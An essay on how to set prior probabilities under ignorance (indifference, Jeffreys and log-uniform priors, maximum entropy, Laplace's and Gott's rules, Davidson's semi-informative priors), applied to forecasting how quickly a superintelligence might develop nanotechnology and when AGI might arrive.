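Jaynes hoped that symmetry would select one distribution where equal weights allowed several. Norton argues that someone who is ignorant enough faces too many symmetries for any distribution to satisfy. His example is a quantity known only to lie between 0 and 1. We can redescribe it in many ways that swap the two ends of the range and restore the original value when applied twice. Complete ignorance gives us no reason to change our distribution under any of these redescriptions, but Norton proves that no probability distribution stays the same under all of them.

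Two redescriptions of the range from one minute to 30 years are enough to show the conflict. We can replace the development time T with the time to spare, 30 years plus one minute minus T, which has the same limits. A distribution that stays the same under this exchange must have its median in the middle of the range, at 15 years. We can also replace T with one minute times 30 years divided by T, which is proportional to speed and has the same limits. A distribution that stays the same under this second exchange must have a median of 2.8 days, so no distribution can stay the same under both. Jaynes suggested in 1973 that the wine and water problem might be overdetermined in this way. Norton notes that Jaynes's final book omits this admission, although no one had found a solution in the meantime.

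Norton adds a test based on negation. In his example, a coded message concerns two claims, "land" and "sea", and we know nothing about whether either is true. We believe that number 6 in the code book stands for "sea", but then learn that the sender is using a different book, in which every number stands for the opposite, so 6 means "not sea". If we really know nothing, our confidence in message 6 should stay the same. We must therefore be as confident in "sea" as in "not sea", and likewise for every other claim that could be either true or false. All these probabilities would have to be 1/2, which repeats the problem of the book that has a probability of 1/2 of being red, 1/2 of being black and 1/2 of being blue.

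Most philosophers blame the principle of indifference for these contradictions. Norton thinks the principle is close to a platitude and instead rejects the assumption that ignorance can be represented by a probability distribution. In his account, a completely ignorant person has the same non-numerical degree of belief in every claim that is neither necessarily true nor necessarily false. For nanotechnology, that person would believe "within an hour", "within a week", "within ten years" and "later than that" to the same degree, and so would have no median. Norton concludes that equal probabilities are proper only for someone who already knows enough to identify the right partition, so a forecaster who announces a median of three days is claiming to have that knowledge.

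The drawback of Norton's account is that complete ignorance offers very little guidance. The ignorant person is no more confident in "within ten years" than in "within an hour", even though the longer period includes the shorter one. Benétreau-Dupin (2015), in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, agrees with Norton that a uniform distribution represents ignorance poorly, but keeps probabilities. He represents an ignorant person by a whole set of differing distributions. If the set contained the three distributions in the table, the probability of finishing within a week would range from 0.06% to 99.99%. Under one decision rule for such sets, a person has to prefer an action only if it has the higher expected value on every distribution. With a range that wide, the rule would often fail to settle whether to prepare for a fast outcome.

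In *Principles of Indifference*, Eva tries to defend the principle by replacing numerical credences with judgements about which of two claims deserves more confidence.

### White's defence

The philosopher Roger White argued in 2010 that critics had abandoned the principle too quickly. In his version, we should have equal credence in two claims if our evidence supports them equally. We must first judge that the support is equal, and White thinks the mistake lies in those judgements, which lead to contradictions before anyone assigns a probability.

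His argument carries over to development times. Suppose someone accepts both of these judgements:

- The evidence supports "under 15 years" exactly as well as "15 to 30 years", because they are equal intervals of time.
- The evidence supports "under two minutes" exactly as well as "two minutes to 30 years", because they are equal intervals of speed.

Evidence must support "two minutes to 30 years" at least as well as "15 to 30 years", since the longer range includes the shorter one. Given the two judgements of equal support, it must then support "under two minutes" at least as well as "under 15 years". That can only be true if the time between two minutes and 15 years adds no support, which seems absurd when the evidence does not rule any of it out. This argument does not use numerical probabilities or the principle of indifference. White concludes that anyone who compares how well evidence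 supports different claims faces the paradox, and that the right response is to give up one of the two judgements.

White treats the result as a sign of error, but Norton would not find it absurd, because a person in complete ignorance, as Norton describes it, has the same degree of belief in "under two minutes" as in "under 15 years". Other critics deny that two claims must be equally supported whenever we have no reason to favour either, because the evidence may fail to rank them, as Keynes believed. *Impermissive Bayesianism* also argues that White's defence fails.

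Even if White's defence of the principle succeeds, it gives little support to the three-day estimate. White can keep the principle because he requires the forecaster to reject at least one of the symmetries between intervals of time and intervals of speed. The principle does not determine which to reject, or whether equal ratios of time deserve equal weight instead. The forecaster needs other grounds for those judgements, which determine whether the median is two minutes, three days or 15 years.

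## Mathematical arguments for spreading probability over orders of magnitude

Defending the three-day estimate requires a reason to give equal probability to equal ratios of time, rather than to equal intervals of time or speed. The best available reason is that minutes and hours are human conventions, so someone who has no idea how long a task takes should make the same forecast in either unit. This requirement leads almost directly to the log-uniform distribution. But the argument applies only to people who know nothing about the scale of the answer, and anyone forecasting nanotechnology knows something about it.

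### Changing the unit of time

Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, imagined two observers who want to estimate how often some event occurs, but whose watches run at different rates. Neither knows anything about the time scale of the process. Jaynes held that people with the same prior information should assign the same prior probabilities, so both observers must start from the same formula even though their watches differ.

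We can apply his reasoning to a development time T. Suppose one forecaster measures T in hours and spreads credence over it with density f, so that a short interval of length dT has probability f(T) dT. Another measures in minutes, which makes every number c = 60 times as large, and uses a density g. Both are describing the same durations, so

f(T) dT = g(cT) c dT, and therefore f(T) = c g(cT).

If neither forecaster has any idea of the scale, the problem in hours looks to one exactly as the problem in minutes looks to the other. By Jaynes's rule, f and g must then be the same function:

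f(T) = c f(cT).

This must hold for every conversion factor c. Setting T = 1 gives f(c) = f(1)/c, and since c can be any positive number, the density at every T has the form

f(T) = k/T,

where k is a constant. The probability that T lies between a and b is then k ln(b/a), which depends only on the ratio of b to a. Every factor of ten gets the same probability, as in the log-uniform distribution.

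The statement "the work will take between one and two units of time" illustrates the requirement. Under a uniform distribution that covers both one to two minutes and one to two hours, the statement is 60 times as likely to be true if the unit is an hour as it is if the unit is a minute. Under the density k/T, it is equally likely to be true with either unit.

However, this derivation doesn't show that the density must be proportional to 1/T. The density k/T is improper, meaning that it integrates to infinity over all positive times, so k has no definite value and only comparisons between intervals are meaningful. Other densities also give the same comparisons in every unit. Under a constant density, for example, "two to four" is twice as likely as "one to two" whatever the unit. The same is true of every density proportional to a power of T, with a different ratio for each power, so ignorance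 of the unit only narrows the choice to powers of T.

### Agreement between time and speed

Suppose the density for the time T is proportional to Tⁿ. We can determine n by adding a second requirement, that the densities for time and speed have the same form. The density for the speed S = 1/T is proportional to S^(−n−2), so the two forms match only if n = −n − 2, which gives n = −1. The density for T is therefore proportional to 1/T.

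Wolfram Data Repository's *A Catalog of Jeffreys Priors* presents a similar argument for the width of a bell curve and its reciprocal, but overstates the result by claiming that the symmetry between them is enough to single out this density. Infinitely many distributions treat a quantity and its reciprocal alike, as the wine and water problem showed. To exclude the rest, we must also require that the distribution stay the same under a change of unit.

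The log-uniform distribution removes the conflict between the medians of 15 years and two minutes, which came from the same limits. Spreading credence evenly over log T also spreads it evenly over log(1/T), because log(1/T) = −log T. Between one minute and 30 years, the median is 2.8 days whether the forecaster starts from T or 1/T.

The British geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys had proposed the 1/T density in the 1930s for any quantity known to be positive. According to Jaynes, Jeffreys chose it because it assigns the same probabilities whether it is applied to a quantity or to any power of that quantity. For example, suppose the total labour on a project grows with the square of time. Giving equal weight to equal amounts of labour puts the median at about 21 years, but giving equal weight to equal ratios of labour puts it at 2.8 days, the same as for equal ratios of time.

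The argument does not extend to addition. Suppose that the work takes between one minute and 30 years, and that the superintelligence must first wait seven days for equipment to arrive. If the working time is log-uniform, the median for the whole project is 7 + 2.8 = 9.8 days. If the total time is log-uniform instead, it ranges from seven days to slightly more than 30 years and has a median of about 277 days. Invariance under unit changes and reciprocals does not determine which of the two quantities should be log-uniform. Such sums are common in real projects because one step often has to wait for another.

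### Durations and dates

The example of the two watches illustrates a general method. Jaynes asked which changes to a problem turn it into an equivalent one, and required the prior to stay the same under all of them. Mathematicians call a collection of such changes a transformation group if we can undo each change and if any two in succession amount to another change in the collection. Conversions between units form a group. For example, converting minutes to hours and then hours to days is the same as converting minutes to days.

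Laplace had applied indifference to events, and Jaynes described this method as applying it to problems instead. He thought that intuitions about which events are equally likely are often wrong, whereas the statement of a problem determines which changes leave it the same. He later applied the method to the problem of drawing a random chord in a circle.

A different group gives a different prior. Suppose the unknown is a date x on a calendar, and we have no idea where on the calendar it falls. Moving every date by b years then leaves the problem as it was, so

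f(x) = f(x + b) for every b,

and only a constant density satisfies this. Ignorance of the starting point leads to a uniform distribution, and ignorance of the unit leads to a log-uniform one.

This gives the three-day estimate some support that the competing estimates lack. We measure the time to nanotechnology from the arrival of superintelligence, so moving the starting point would change the question, but the unit of time is arbitrary. On Jaynes's approach, someone ignorant of scale should therefore use ratios of time. The fact that a duration is positive does not justify this by itself. Jaynes warned that a suitable formula can turn any unknown date into a positive number, and that the 1/T rule would be wrong for the result.

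Norton objected that a completely ignorant person faces more symmetries than any distribution can satisfy. Jaynes had partly conceded this in 1968, when he wrote that "complete initial ignorance" alone is too vague to determine a prior. We also have to specify which changes make no difference to us. The log-uniform prior therefore depends on a positive claim that rescaling every duration leaves the problem unchanged.

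### What a forecaster knows about scale

That claim cannot be strictly true of any real forecast. The density k/T gives probabilities only after the forecaster sets lower and upper limits on T, and a limit such as "one minute" specifies a scale. Changing that limit to one hour because we had switched units would change the forecast.

Jaynes accepted that in practice we always know something about scale, since no earthly problem remains equivalent when its scale changes from an atom to a galaxy. He argued that the 1/T form still holds within whatever range expresses our ignorance. He also thought it absurd to reject the idea of complete ignorance because nobody is completely ignorant, comparing this to rejecting geometry because no physical point exists.

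The defence works well when data will follow. In Jaynes's example with the watches, an observer who counts n events in a time t updates the density for the rate λ to one proportional to λⁿ⁻¹e^(−λt). Once one event has occurred, this density has a finite total, and the observer no longer needs limits. If no event has occurred, the total is still infinite. Nobody has seen a superintelligence develop nanotechnology, so a forecaster of that event still needs limits.

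Within the limits, too, a forecaster usually knows something about scale. Jaynes supplied a test: if a change of scale makes the problem look different to us in any way, we had prior knowledge about the scale. For example, a reliable message from the future might read that the work took "between two and four" units of time, with the name of the unit illegible. The three-day forecast gives two to four minutes and two to four years the same probability, 4.2% each. A forecaster will probably not find them equally plausible if they know that people work in shifts, that a parcel takes a day or more to arrive, and that chemical reactions and machines have limited speeds.

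Even mild knowledge of this kind has a large effect. Suppose a forecaster keeps the limits of one minute and 30 years but thinks each factor of ten above one day is twice as likely as each factor of ten below it. The median rises from 2.8 days to 17. This is still not a confident view about shipping times, since it gives durations under a day a probability of 28%.

### Maximum entropy

Forecasters who know something, but not much, can turn to the principle of maximum entropy. It tells them to choose, among all the distributions that fit their stated knowledge, the one that is least committed otherwise. For n alternatives with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the entropy is

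H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Entropy is zero when one alternative is certain and highest when all are equally probable. Four equally probable alternatives have an entropy of 2 bits, while probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% have an entropy of 1.36 bits. If we know only the list of alternatives, maximum entropy therefore gives the same answer as the principle of indifference. If we also know that a die's average throw is 4.5, rather than the 3.5 of a fair die, maximum entropy gives probabilities that rise from about 5% for a one to 35% for a six.

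For a continuous quantity, the formula needs an extra ingredient. Jaynes started from a list of separate points, made the points ever denser, and arrived at

H = −∫ p(T) log [p(T)/m(T)] dT.

The function m(T), called the measure, describes how densely the points lie along the range. When a forecaster knows only that T lies between a and b, the distribution with the highest entropy is m(T), rescaled to add up to 1.

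The forecaster's choice of scale therefore determines the forecast. Measures that are constant over time, over its logarithm and over speed give the three conflicting forecasts for nanotechnology, and each forecast has maximum entropy relative to its own measure. Jaynes called the lack of a rule for choosing m(T) the shortcoming of the method and proposed using transformation groups to choose it, so the case for three days again depends on ignorance of scale.

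Maximum entropy is more informative when the forecaster knows more than the limits. Suppose they know the mean duration μ but no upper limit, and use a constant measure over time. Jaynes's general solution then becomes the exponential distribution, with density

p(T) = (1/μ) e^(−T/μ).

The probability that the work is finished by time t is 1 − e^(−t/μ). Setting this equal to 1/2 gives

median = μ ln 2 ≈ 0.69μ.

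The log-uniform forecast from one minute to 30 years has a mean of 1.8 years. Someone who knew only that mean would get an exponential distribution with a median of about 15 months, more than 160 times the log-uniform median of about three days. But nobody knows the mean. A forecaster would have to estimate it from comparable projects, and one who had a record of those would have little need for the principle of indifference.

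Maximum entropy can reveal missing knowledge when an experiment is repeatable. Jaynes showed that its distribution matches the frequencies that repeated trials can produce in the greatest number of ways, given the known constraints. If the observed frequencies keep differing from the prediction, the experimenter has probably left out a constraint. Josiah Willard Gibbs's theory of heat, from around 1900, amounted to maximum entropy and gave the wrong heat capacities. Physicists later found the missing constraint, that energy comes in discrete levels. Nanotechnology can be developed for the first time only once, so a forecaster cannot use repeated trials to discover that something was left out.

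### Whether humility requires a later date

Entropy has also come up in arguments about when advanced AI will arrive. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra wrote a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy that estimated how much computation such an AI would need, using comparisons with biological systems such as the human brain. According to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, she gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

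*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) attacks this approach in an imaginary dialogue, in which a character called Humbali keeps accusing Yudkowsky of overconfidence. Humbali argues that someone who expects AI before 2050 puts more probability on each possible year than Open Philanthropy does, so their distribution has lower entropy. He concludes that, to the extent they might be wrong, they should move towards maximum entropy and hence towards a later median. Yudkowsky left readers to work out whether that follows. Some complained that Humbali was a straw man, but his argument sounds reasonable and its flaw takes some work to find.

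Humbali's arithmetic is correct on a scale of calendar years. A uniform distribution over the next 20 years has an entropy of 4.3 bits and a median of 10 years, while one over the next 60 years has an entropy of 5.9 bits and a median of 30 years. The range starts at the present, so it can only widen towards the future.

One reader of the dialogue asked which measure Humbali's entropy referred to. On a logarithmic scale, the range can grow in both directions. A log-uniform distribution from one to 100 years has a median of 10 years. If the forecaster lowers the bottom of the range to 0.01 years to allow for much earlier arrival of AI, the entropy relative to that scale rises and the median falls to one year, so greater uncertainty makes the forecast earlier. The same reader pointed out that an infinite future has no maximum-entropy starting point to return to, because both the constant density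 and 1/T are improper.

Someone can also hold a high-entropy distribution and still be very confident. Another reader gave the example of a uniform distribution over the next 10,000 years. Its entropy is very high, but someone who holds it is 99% sure that AI will not arrive in the next century.

When an estimate might be wrong, it is better to ask what the error might be than simply to widen the error bars. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Humbali wants to put wider error bars around an estimate that evolution used about 10⁴³ operations to produce human intelligence. Yudkowsky replies that the estimate was predictably too high, because people find methods that need less computation as their knowledge grows. A wider interval around 10⁴³ would still be centred too high.

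The same complaint applies to the three-day estimate. A forecaster worried about overconfidence might extend the range tenfold at both ends, to between six seconds and 300 years, but this leaves the median unchanged at 2.8 days. A forecaster worried that one minute is too short for physical work would instead raise the lower limit. That makes the median later, even though it narrows the range and lowers the entropy on the logarithmic scale.

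In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues for wide distributions without relying on entropy. He argues that informed people have disagreed for so long about when transformative AI will arrive that nobody should be confident in a narrow range of years. Many experts are also very uncertain. By Ord's account, even Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, gives AI a 10% chance of matching top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks within a year, a 50% chance within four years and a 10% chance of taking more than 25 years. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three years to 100 years.

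A wider distribution is not necessarily a later one on this view either. One commenter on the essay reported that accounting for other experts' opinions made his distribution a little wider and his median a little later, but also raised his probability for very early dates.

Both forecasts look more like spreads over ratios than over years, because each median is closer to the logarithmic midpoint of its interval than to the ordinary midpoint. Ord's median is 12 years away, and the midpoint of his interval is about 17 years away on a logarithmic scale and 52 on an ordinary one. Kokotajlo's median is four years away, and the corresponding midpoints are five and 13 years. This modestly supports thinking about uncertain durations in orders of magnitude, although two people's judgements cannot show that the scale is correct.

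However, the three-day forecast's 80% interval is far wider than Ord's. Its ends differ by a factor of more than 500,000, compared with about 33 for Ord's, which he calls deeply uncertain. Disagreement among experts justifies Ord's range because the experts have evidence and have drawn different conclusions from it. No comparable body of opinion supports the range from one minute to 30 years.

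## Forecasting models that start from equal weights and update on failure so far

Once work on a project begins, each day without success is evidence that should change the forecast. Several models update this way for projects that have not yet succeeded. They differ in what they weight equally, such as every possible yearly chance of success or every possible fraction of the total wait that has already passed, and their medians for nanotechnology range from days to centuries.

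### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace used the rule of succession to estimate how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only how often it has risen so far. The rule also gives a probability for something that has never happened.

Suppose each year of research has the same unknown probability p of producing molecular nanotechnology. Knowing nothing about p, we give equal weight to equal intervals between 0 and 1. For a given p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Bayes's theorem then gives the updated density

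(n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ,

where the factor n + 1 makes the total equal 1. The probability of success in the next year is the average value of p under this density:

∫₀¹ p (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2).

The result is the same as if we had seen one success and one failure before the real trials began, and then counted the share of successes. The probability that the next m years all fail is the average of (1 − p)ᵐ, which comes to (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). Setting this equal to 1/2 gives

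median further wait = n + 1 trials.

Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, his book on molecular nanotechnology, in 1986. If we count the 40 years since then as 40 failed trials, the probability of success in the next year is 1/42, or 2.4%, and the median wait is another 41 years, until 2067. This forecast is for human research only, because humans did all the work in those 40 years.

A superintelligence has no recorded failures, so n = 0 and the rule gives a 50% chance of success on the first trial. The median is therefore one trial, whether a trial lasts an hour or a year. A forecaster could get the three-day estimate by deciding that a trial lasts three days.

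The length of a trial matters much less after many failures. If we count the years since 1986 as 480 months, the median further wait is 481 months, or 40 years and one month.

### Gott's argument from present age

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached almost the same forecast in 1993 by a different route. He assumed that when we observe something in progress, we do not do so at a special moment in its existence. If every position within its total duration is equally likely, there is a 50% chance that we are in the first half, so the median future duration equals the past duration. More generally, the probability that the future lasts at least x times as long as the past is

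1/(1 + x).

Gott said he thought of this at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, a 2000 critique by the physicist Carlton Caves, repeats his account. Gott reasoned that there was a 50% chance he was in the middle half of the Wall's existence, which would make its future between one-third and three times as long as its past. He told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between two and two-thirds and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

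Gott's rule, applied to the wait for nanotechnology since 1986, gives a median of 40 more years, a 50% interval from 13 to 120 years, and a 95% interval from about one year to 1,560 years.

The main objection is that giving every position equal weight does not justify a prediction once we know the age. Half of our observations, averaged over all ages, may well fall in the first half of whatever we observe, but a particular age can itself be a clue to the position. For example, a person aged 90 is almost certainly in the second half of life, yet Gott's rule gives them even odds of reaching 180. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), Caves argued that both usual derivations of the rule are flawed and that there is no justification for using it indiscriminately.

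The rule can be derived by adding a prior for the total duration. Eastmond, in *The Doomsday Argument, Consciousness and Many Worlds*, sets out Gott's own version of this, which concerns the number of humans who will ever live. The same steps work for a duration T. Start with a density proportional to 1/T. If every moment is equally likely to be the present, the probability density of observing an age t is 1/T for any T longer than t. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives t/T², so that

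P(T < M) = 1 − t/M.

This equals 1/2 when M = 2t, so the median future is as long as the past. The starting density is the improper 1/T prior of Jeffreys and Jaynes, which becomes proper after the update. Gott's rule therefore depends on the same ignorance of scale as the three-day estimate, and it fails for a 90-year-old because we know roughly how long people live.

The forecast also depends on what we weight equally. A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested giving equal weight to each person interested in the timing of AI instead of to each moment in time. If the number of these people grows exponentially, most of them live near the end of the wait, and the median person is only one doubling away from it. For example, if interest in nanotechnology doubled every ten years, the median further wait would be about ten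 years instead of 40.

### Three days without success

Gott's rule does not apply to someone who watches a project from its start, because they did not arrive at a random moment. They can instead rule out every total duration shorter than the time already elapsed.

Take the log-uniform prior from one minute to 30 years, and suppose that a superintelligence has worked on nanotechnology for three days without success. The prior gave 50.5% to durations of up to three days. Removing these and rescaling the other 49.5% leaves a log-uniform distribution from three days to 10,957 days, so

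median = √(3 × 10,957) ≈ 181 days.

The forecaster who expected even odds of success by about now expects them about six months after the start.

| Time without success | Median, counted from the start | Success before the elapsed time doubles | More than a year in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 days | n/a | 21% |
| 1 hour | 21 days | 6% | 27% |
| 1 day | 105 days | 7% | 37% |
| 3 days | 181 days | 8% | 41% |
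| 30 days | 1.6 years | 12% | 58% |
| 1 year | 5.5 years | 20% | 100% |

Under Gott's rule, every entry in the third column would be 50%. After three days of failure, the rule gives a median of three more days, while the log-uniform forecast gives 178. Both start from the 1/T density, but Gott's rule multiplies it by another 1/T because it assumes the moment of observation is random, and this shifts probability towards shorter total times.

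The median correctly jumps from three days to six months because the remaining probability covers more than three orders of magnitude. Failure after three days was almost as likely as success, so it shouldn't surprise the forecaster much. But a manager who heard "three days" on Monday and "six months" on Thursday would assume that something had gone badly wrong, even though the original forecast allowed for this outcome.

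Failure also raises the probability that the work will never succeed. If the forecaster began with that probability at 20%, three days of failure raise it to 34%, and the median goes from 22 days to almost four years.

These calculations use only the fact that the work is unfinished. By the third day, a real observer would probably also know whether the first designs had worked, how long the next experiment would take and which materials were on order. That information would usually be more useful for forecasting than the elapsed time.

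### Davidson's repair of Laplace's rule

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson tried to keep what is useful in Laplace's rule while dropping its starting assumption. He forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and for no more money. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research became a field, and received only yearly updates on the resources going into it and on whether AGI existed yet. He asked what probability this person should give to AGI by the end of 2036.

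Laplace's rule gives a 20% probability of AGI by 2036, since after 64 years of failure up to 2020, the probability of 16 more is 65/81, or 80%. Davidson rejected this answer because the same rule, applied in 1956, gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. This initial overestimate also inflates the forecast for 2036. The ten-year figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. It falls to 83% if a trial is two years and rises to 99% if a trial is a month.

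Davidson's more general model has four inputs:

- The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first attempt. It is 1/2 in Laplace's rule.
- The number of virtual successes controls how quickly failures lower that chance. Laplace's rule uses one, and a smaller number means faster updating.
- The start time determines which failures count.
- The trial definition might be a year, or a given increase in research or computing power.

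As Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains, the model treats development as a sequence of attempts, each with the same unknown chance of success. With a first-trial probability of 1/N and one virtual success, the probability of success within the next m trials, after n failures, is

m/(N + n + m − 1),

and the median further wait is N + n − 1 trials. Setting N = 2 gives Laplace's rule.

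The table shows how much the formula's results depend on N. The last two columns apply the formula to human research on nanotechnology since 1986, an application Davidson did not make.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 | Nanotechnology within 10 years | Median further wait for nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 20% | 41 years |
| 1/50 | 12% | 10% | 89 years |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 6.7% | 139 years |
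| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.9% | 339 years |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1,039 years |

The 40 years of failure are the same in every row. They largely determine Laplace's forecast but barely change the forecast of someone who already expected the work to take centuries.

### Choosing the first-trial probability

Davidson derived this number from reference classes, which are groups of comparable cases, rather than from indifference. He asked what each class implied about a year of AI research.

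He considered the most informative class to be ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successful examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. After adjusting for the list containing only successes, he arrived at a cautious estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50. The history of technologies that transformed work and society suggested a figure below 1/130, assuming there have been two. He had the best data on notable mathematical conjectures, which have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year, but they resemble AGI the least.

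A further reference class served as a check. If researchers were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020, and the expected number to arrive within ten years is less than 0.5, the typical first-trial probability should be below 1/100. Anyone who uses this method for nanotechnology should apply the same check, since assigning a high first-trial probability to every speculative technology would predict implausibly many inventions.

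Davidson settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300. He called all these arguments fairly weak and thought someone could reasonably differ from his estimates by a factor of three or more.

One reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the LessWrong version of the Epoch AI guide, thought the whole exercise useless because they doubted that there is a clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability that bears on all later trials. Davidson can partly answer this. A forecaster can choose the first trial's probability so that it gives a believable chance of success over a longer period, such as 10% in the first 20 years. The result then barely depends on where one trial ends and the next begins, though the forecaster still has to judge what chance is believable.

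### Choosing what counts as a trial

If a trial is a calendar year, 2036 is 16 trials away from 2020, no matter how much research takes place. Davidson also tried two definitions that depend on effort: a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far, and a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop an AI system.

Both definitions give higher probabilities because AI research was growing unusually fast. Davidson estimated that researcher-years in AI were growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole, so each year contained more trials than he would expect for a typical field. Computing power grew even faster because prices fell and developers spent more.

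| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

All figures are for AGI by 2036. Changing the definition of a trial nearly quadruples the central estimate, although the isolated person has learned nothing new about how close AGI is.

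The start date and the number of virtual successes matter less once the first-trial probability is low. With calendar years as trials and a first-trial probability of 1/300, counting from 2000 instead of 1956 raises the forecast only from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC reduces it to 0.22% if every year counts equally, but to about 3% if ancient years count for less because technology advanced more slowly then. Using half a virtual success instead of one lowers the forecast from 4.2% to 3.6%.

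Davidson combined the models by giving 30% initial weight to each of the three trial definitions and 10% to AGI being impossible. He then reduced the weight of the models that had given AGI by 2020 the highest probability. His central estimate of the probability of AGI was 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100. If AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, the central estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6%.

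He also tried models in which AGI requires several separate achievements. In these, the chance of success starts very low, rises and then slowly declines. When he kept the probability of success within 100 years the same across models, they differed from the simpler model by less than a factor of two after a few decades. That reassured him about AGI, which already had more than 60 years of research behind it. This agreement doesn't extend to a superintelligence's first days of work on nanotechnology, when the models differ most. A log-uniform prior gives the first hour a 25% chance of success, and a model with several successive steps would give it far less.

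The work made Davidson more suspicious of priors that appeal to simplicity, symmetry or maximum entropy. He recommended basing priors on reference classes wherever possible. He also warned against guessing that something will continue for about as long as it already has. A building that has stood for a month will probably not come down within another month, because we know buildings usually last for years. The guess is reasonable only when something has already lasted much longer than expected.

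### The method in 2026

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed AGI forecasting for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They regard semi-informative priors as useful mainly for checking other models. Forecasts based on computing power or technical trends may share the same errors, while Davidson's method draws on the history of technology more broadly.

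The review's summary of Davidson's results is more questionable. It places the framework's central estimates between the 2030s and the middle of the century, but Davidson's low, central and high estimates of the probability of AGI by 2100 were 5%, 20% and 35%, so none has a median before 2100. According to the review, language models drafted most of its text and its researchers then checked it.

Other forecasts have moved much earlier. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median forecast on the platform Metaculus went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. A 2023 survey of AI researchers had a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, 13 years earlier than the median in a survey from the previous year. The two forecasts use different definitions, and the one on Metaculus is easier to meet than many others.

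Even so, the gap is large. The person in isolation, knowing only that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, would give it a 4.6% chance of arriving by 2036, while the Metaculus forecasters gave it more than 50%. By Bayes's theorem, going from 4.6% to 50% requires evidence about 21 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it does not.

Davidson deliberately left out evidence about what AI systems can do. His forecast was a starting point that readers could update with that evidence. In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. The Metaculus forecasts imply that by 2026 it made them far too low. Nobody can yet check which is right, but the comparison shows that a prior of this kind may contribute little to the final forecast when there is a lot of direct evidence. There is hardly any direct evidence about nanotechnology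 built by a superintelligence, so that forecast stays close to the prior.

### Five per cent for each order of magnitude

Kokotajlo has proposed making such a forecast from amounts of research instead of time. He did so in an exchange with titotal, a pseudonymous critic of nanotechnology forecasts, about whether a million superintelligences could develop nanotechnology within a few years.

Both thought it very likely that some self-replicating technology more impressive than bacteria is possible, although titotal had no idea how impressive it could be and gave at most a 10% chance to the diamond-like version that Drexler had in mind. They also agreed that, if the technology is possible, a galactic civilisation of superintelligences could almost certainly build it in a million years. They disagreed about how strongly this supports the view that it could be built on a single planet in a few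 years.

Kokotajlo's answer was to spread credence over the amount of research needed, beyond what humans have already done. The first extra order of magnitude gets 5% of the probability, the second gets 5% of what remains, and so on. The probability that k extra orders are enough is therefore

1 − 0.95ᵏ.

He did not work out an example, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose that a million superintelligences could do six orders of magnitude more research than humans have done, and a galactic civilisation could do 30. The formula gives 26% for six orders and 79% for 30. If we take it as known that 30 orders are enough, the probability that six are enough is

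0.26/0.79 ≈ 34%.

This gives each order of magnitude nearly equal weight, but the weights shrink slowly, so they add up to 1 even without an upper limit. Exactly equal weights over 30 orders would give six of them a total of 6/30, or 20%. The choice of a 5% rate also matters.

| Share of the remaining probability per order | Six orders are enough | 30 orders are enough | Six, if 30 are known to be enough |
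|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11% | 45% | 25% |
| 5% | 26% | 79% | 34% |
| 10% | 47% | 96% | 49% |

The last column cannot fall below 20%, however small the rate. A forecaster who accepts that 30 orders of magnitude are enough and spreads credence this way must give the million superintelligences a substantial chance because of the galactic case.

Kokotajlo's proposal resembles Davidson's trials based on research effort, since a factor of ten is about 231 successive increases of 1%. But Davidson treats the chance of success per trial as unknown and lowers his estimate of it after each failure, whereas Kokotajlo keeps his 5% fixed however many orders of magnitude have already passed without success.

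titotal objected that the galactic case is misleading because its results do not scale down to Earth. A civilisation could devote one planet to computing, another to storing every element and another to automated laboratories. On Earth, somebody would first have to build the infrastructure, and titotal thought that this alone could easily take more than a year. Without nanotechnology already in hand, titotal doubted that anyone could assemble enough experiments in that time.

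Kokotajlo replied that the difference is one of degree. Time and resources are finite in both cases, and he would account for the difference by spreading credence over orders of magnitude. He also argued that titotal's reasoning would have failed in 1600, when it would have led someone to call cars and flying machines impossible because they could not foresee how much research capacity would grow. titotal answered that a forecast of "at least 100 years" for those inventions would have been correct in 1600, and that many other ideas never worked at all. Kokotajlo countered that progress was about 30 times slower then, judging by the growth of the world economy, so 100 years in 1600 would correspond to about three years today.

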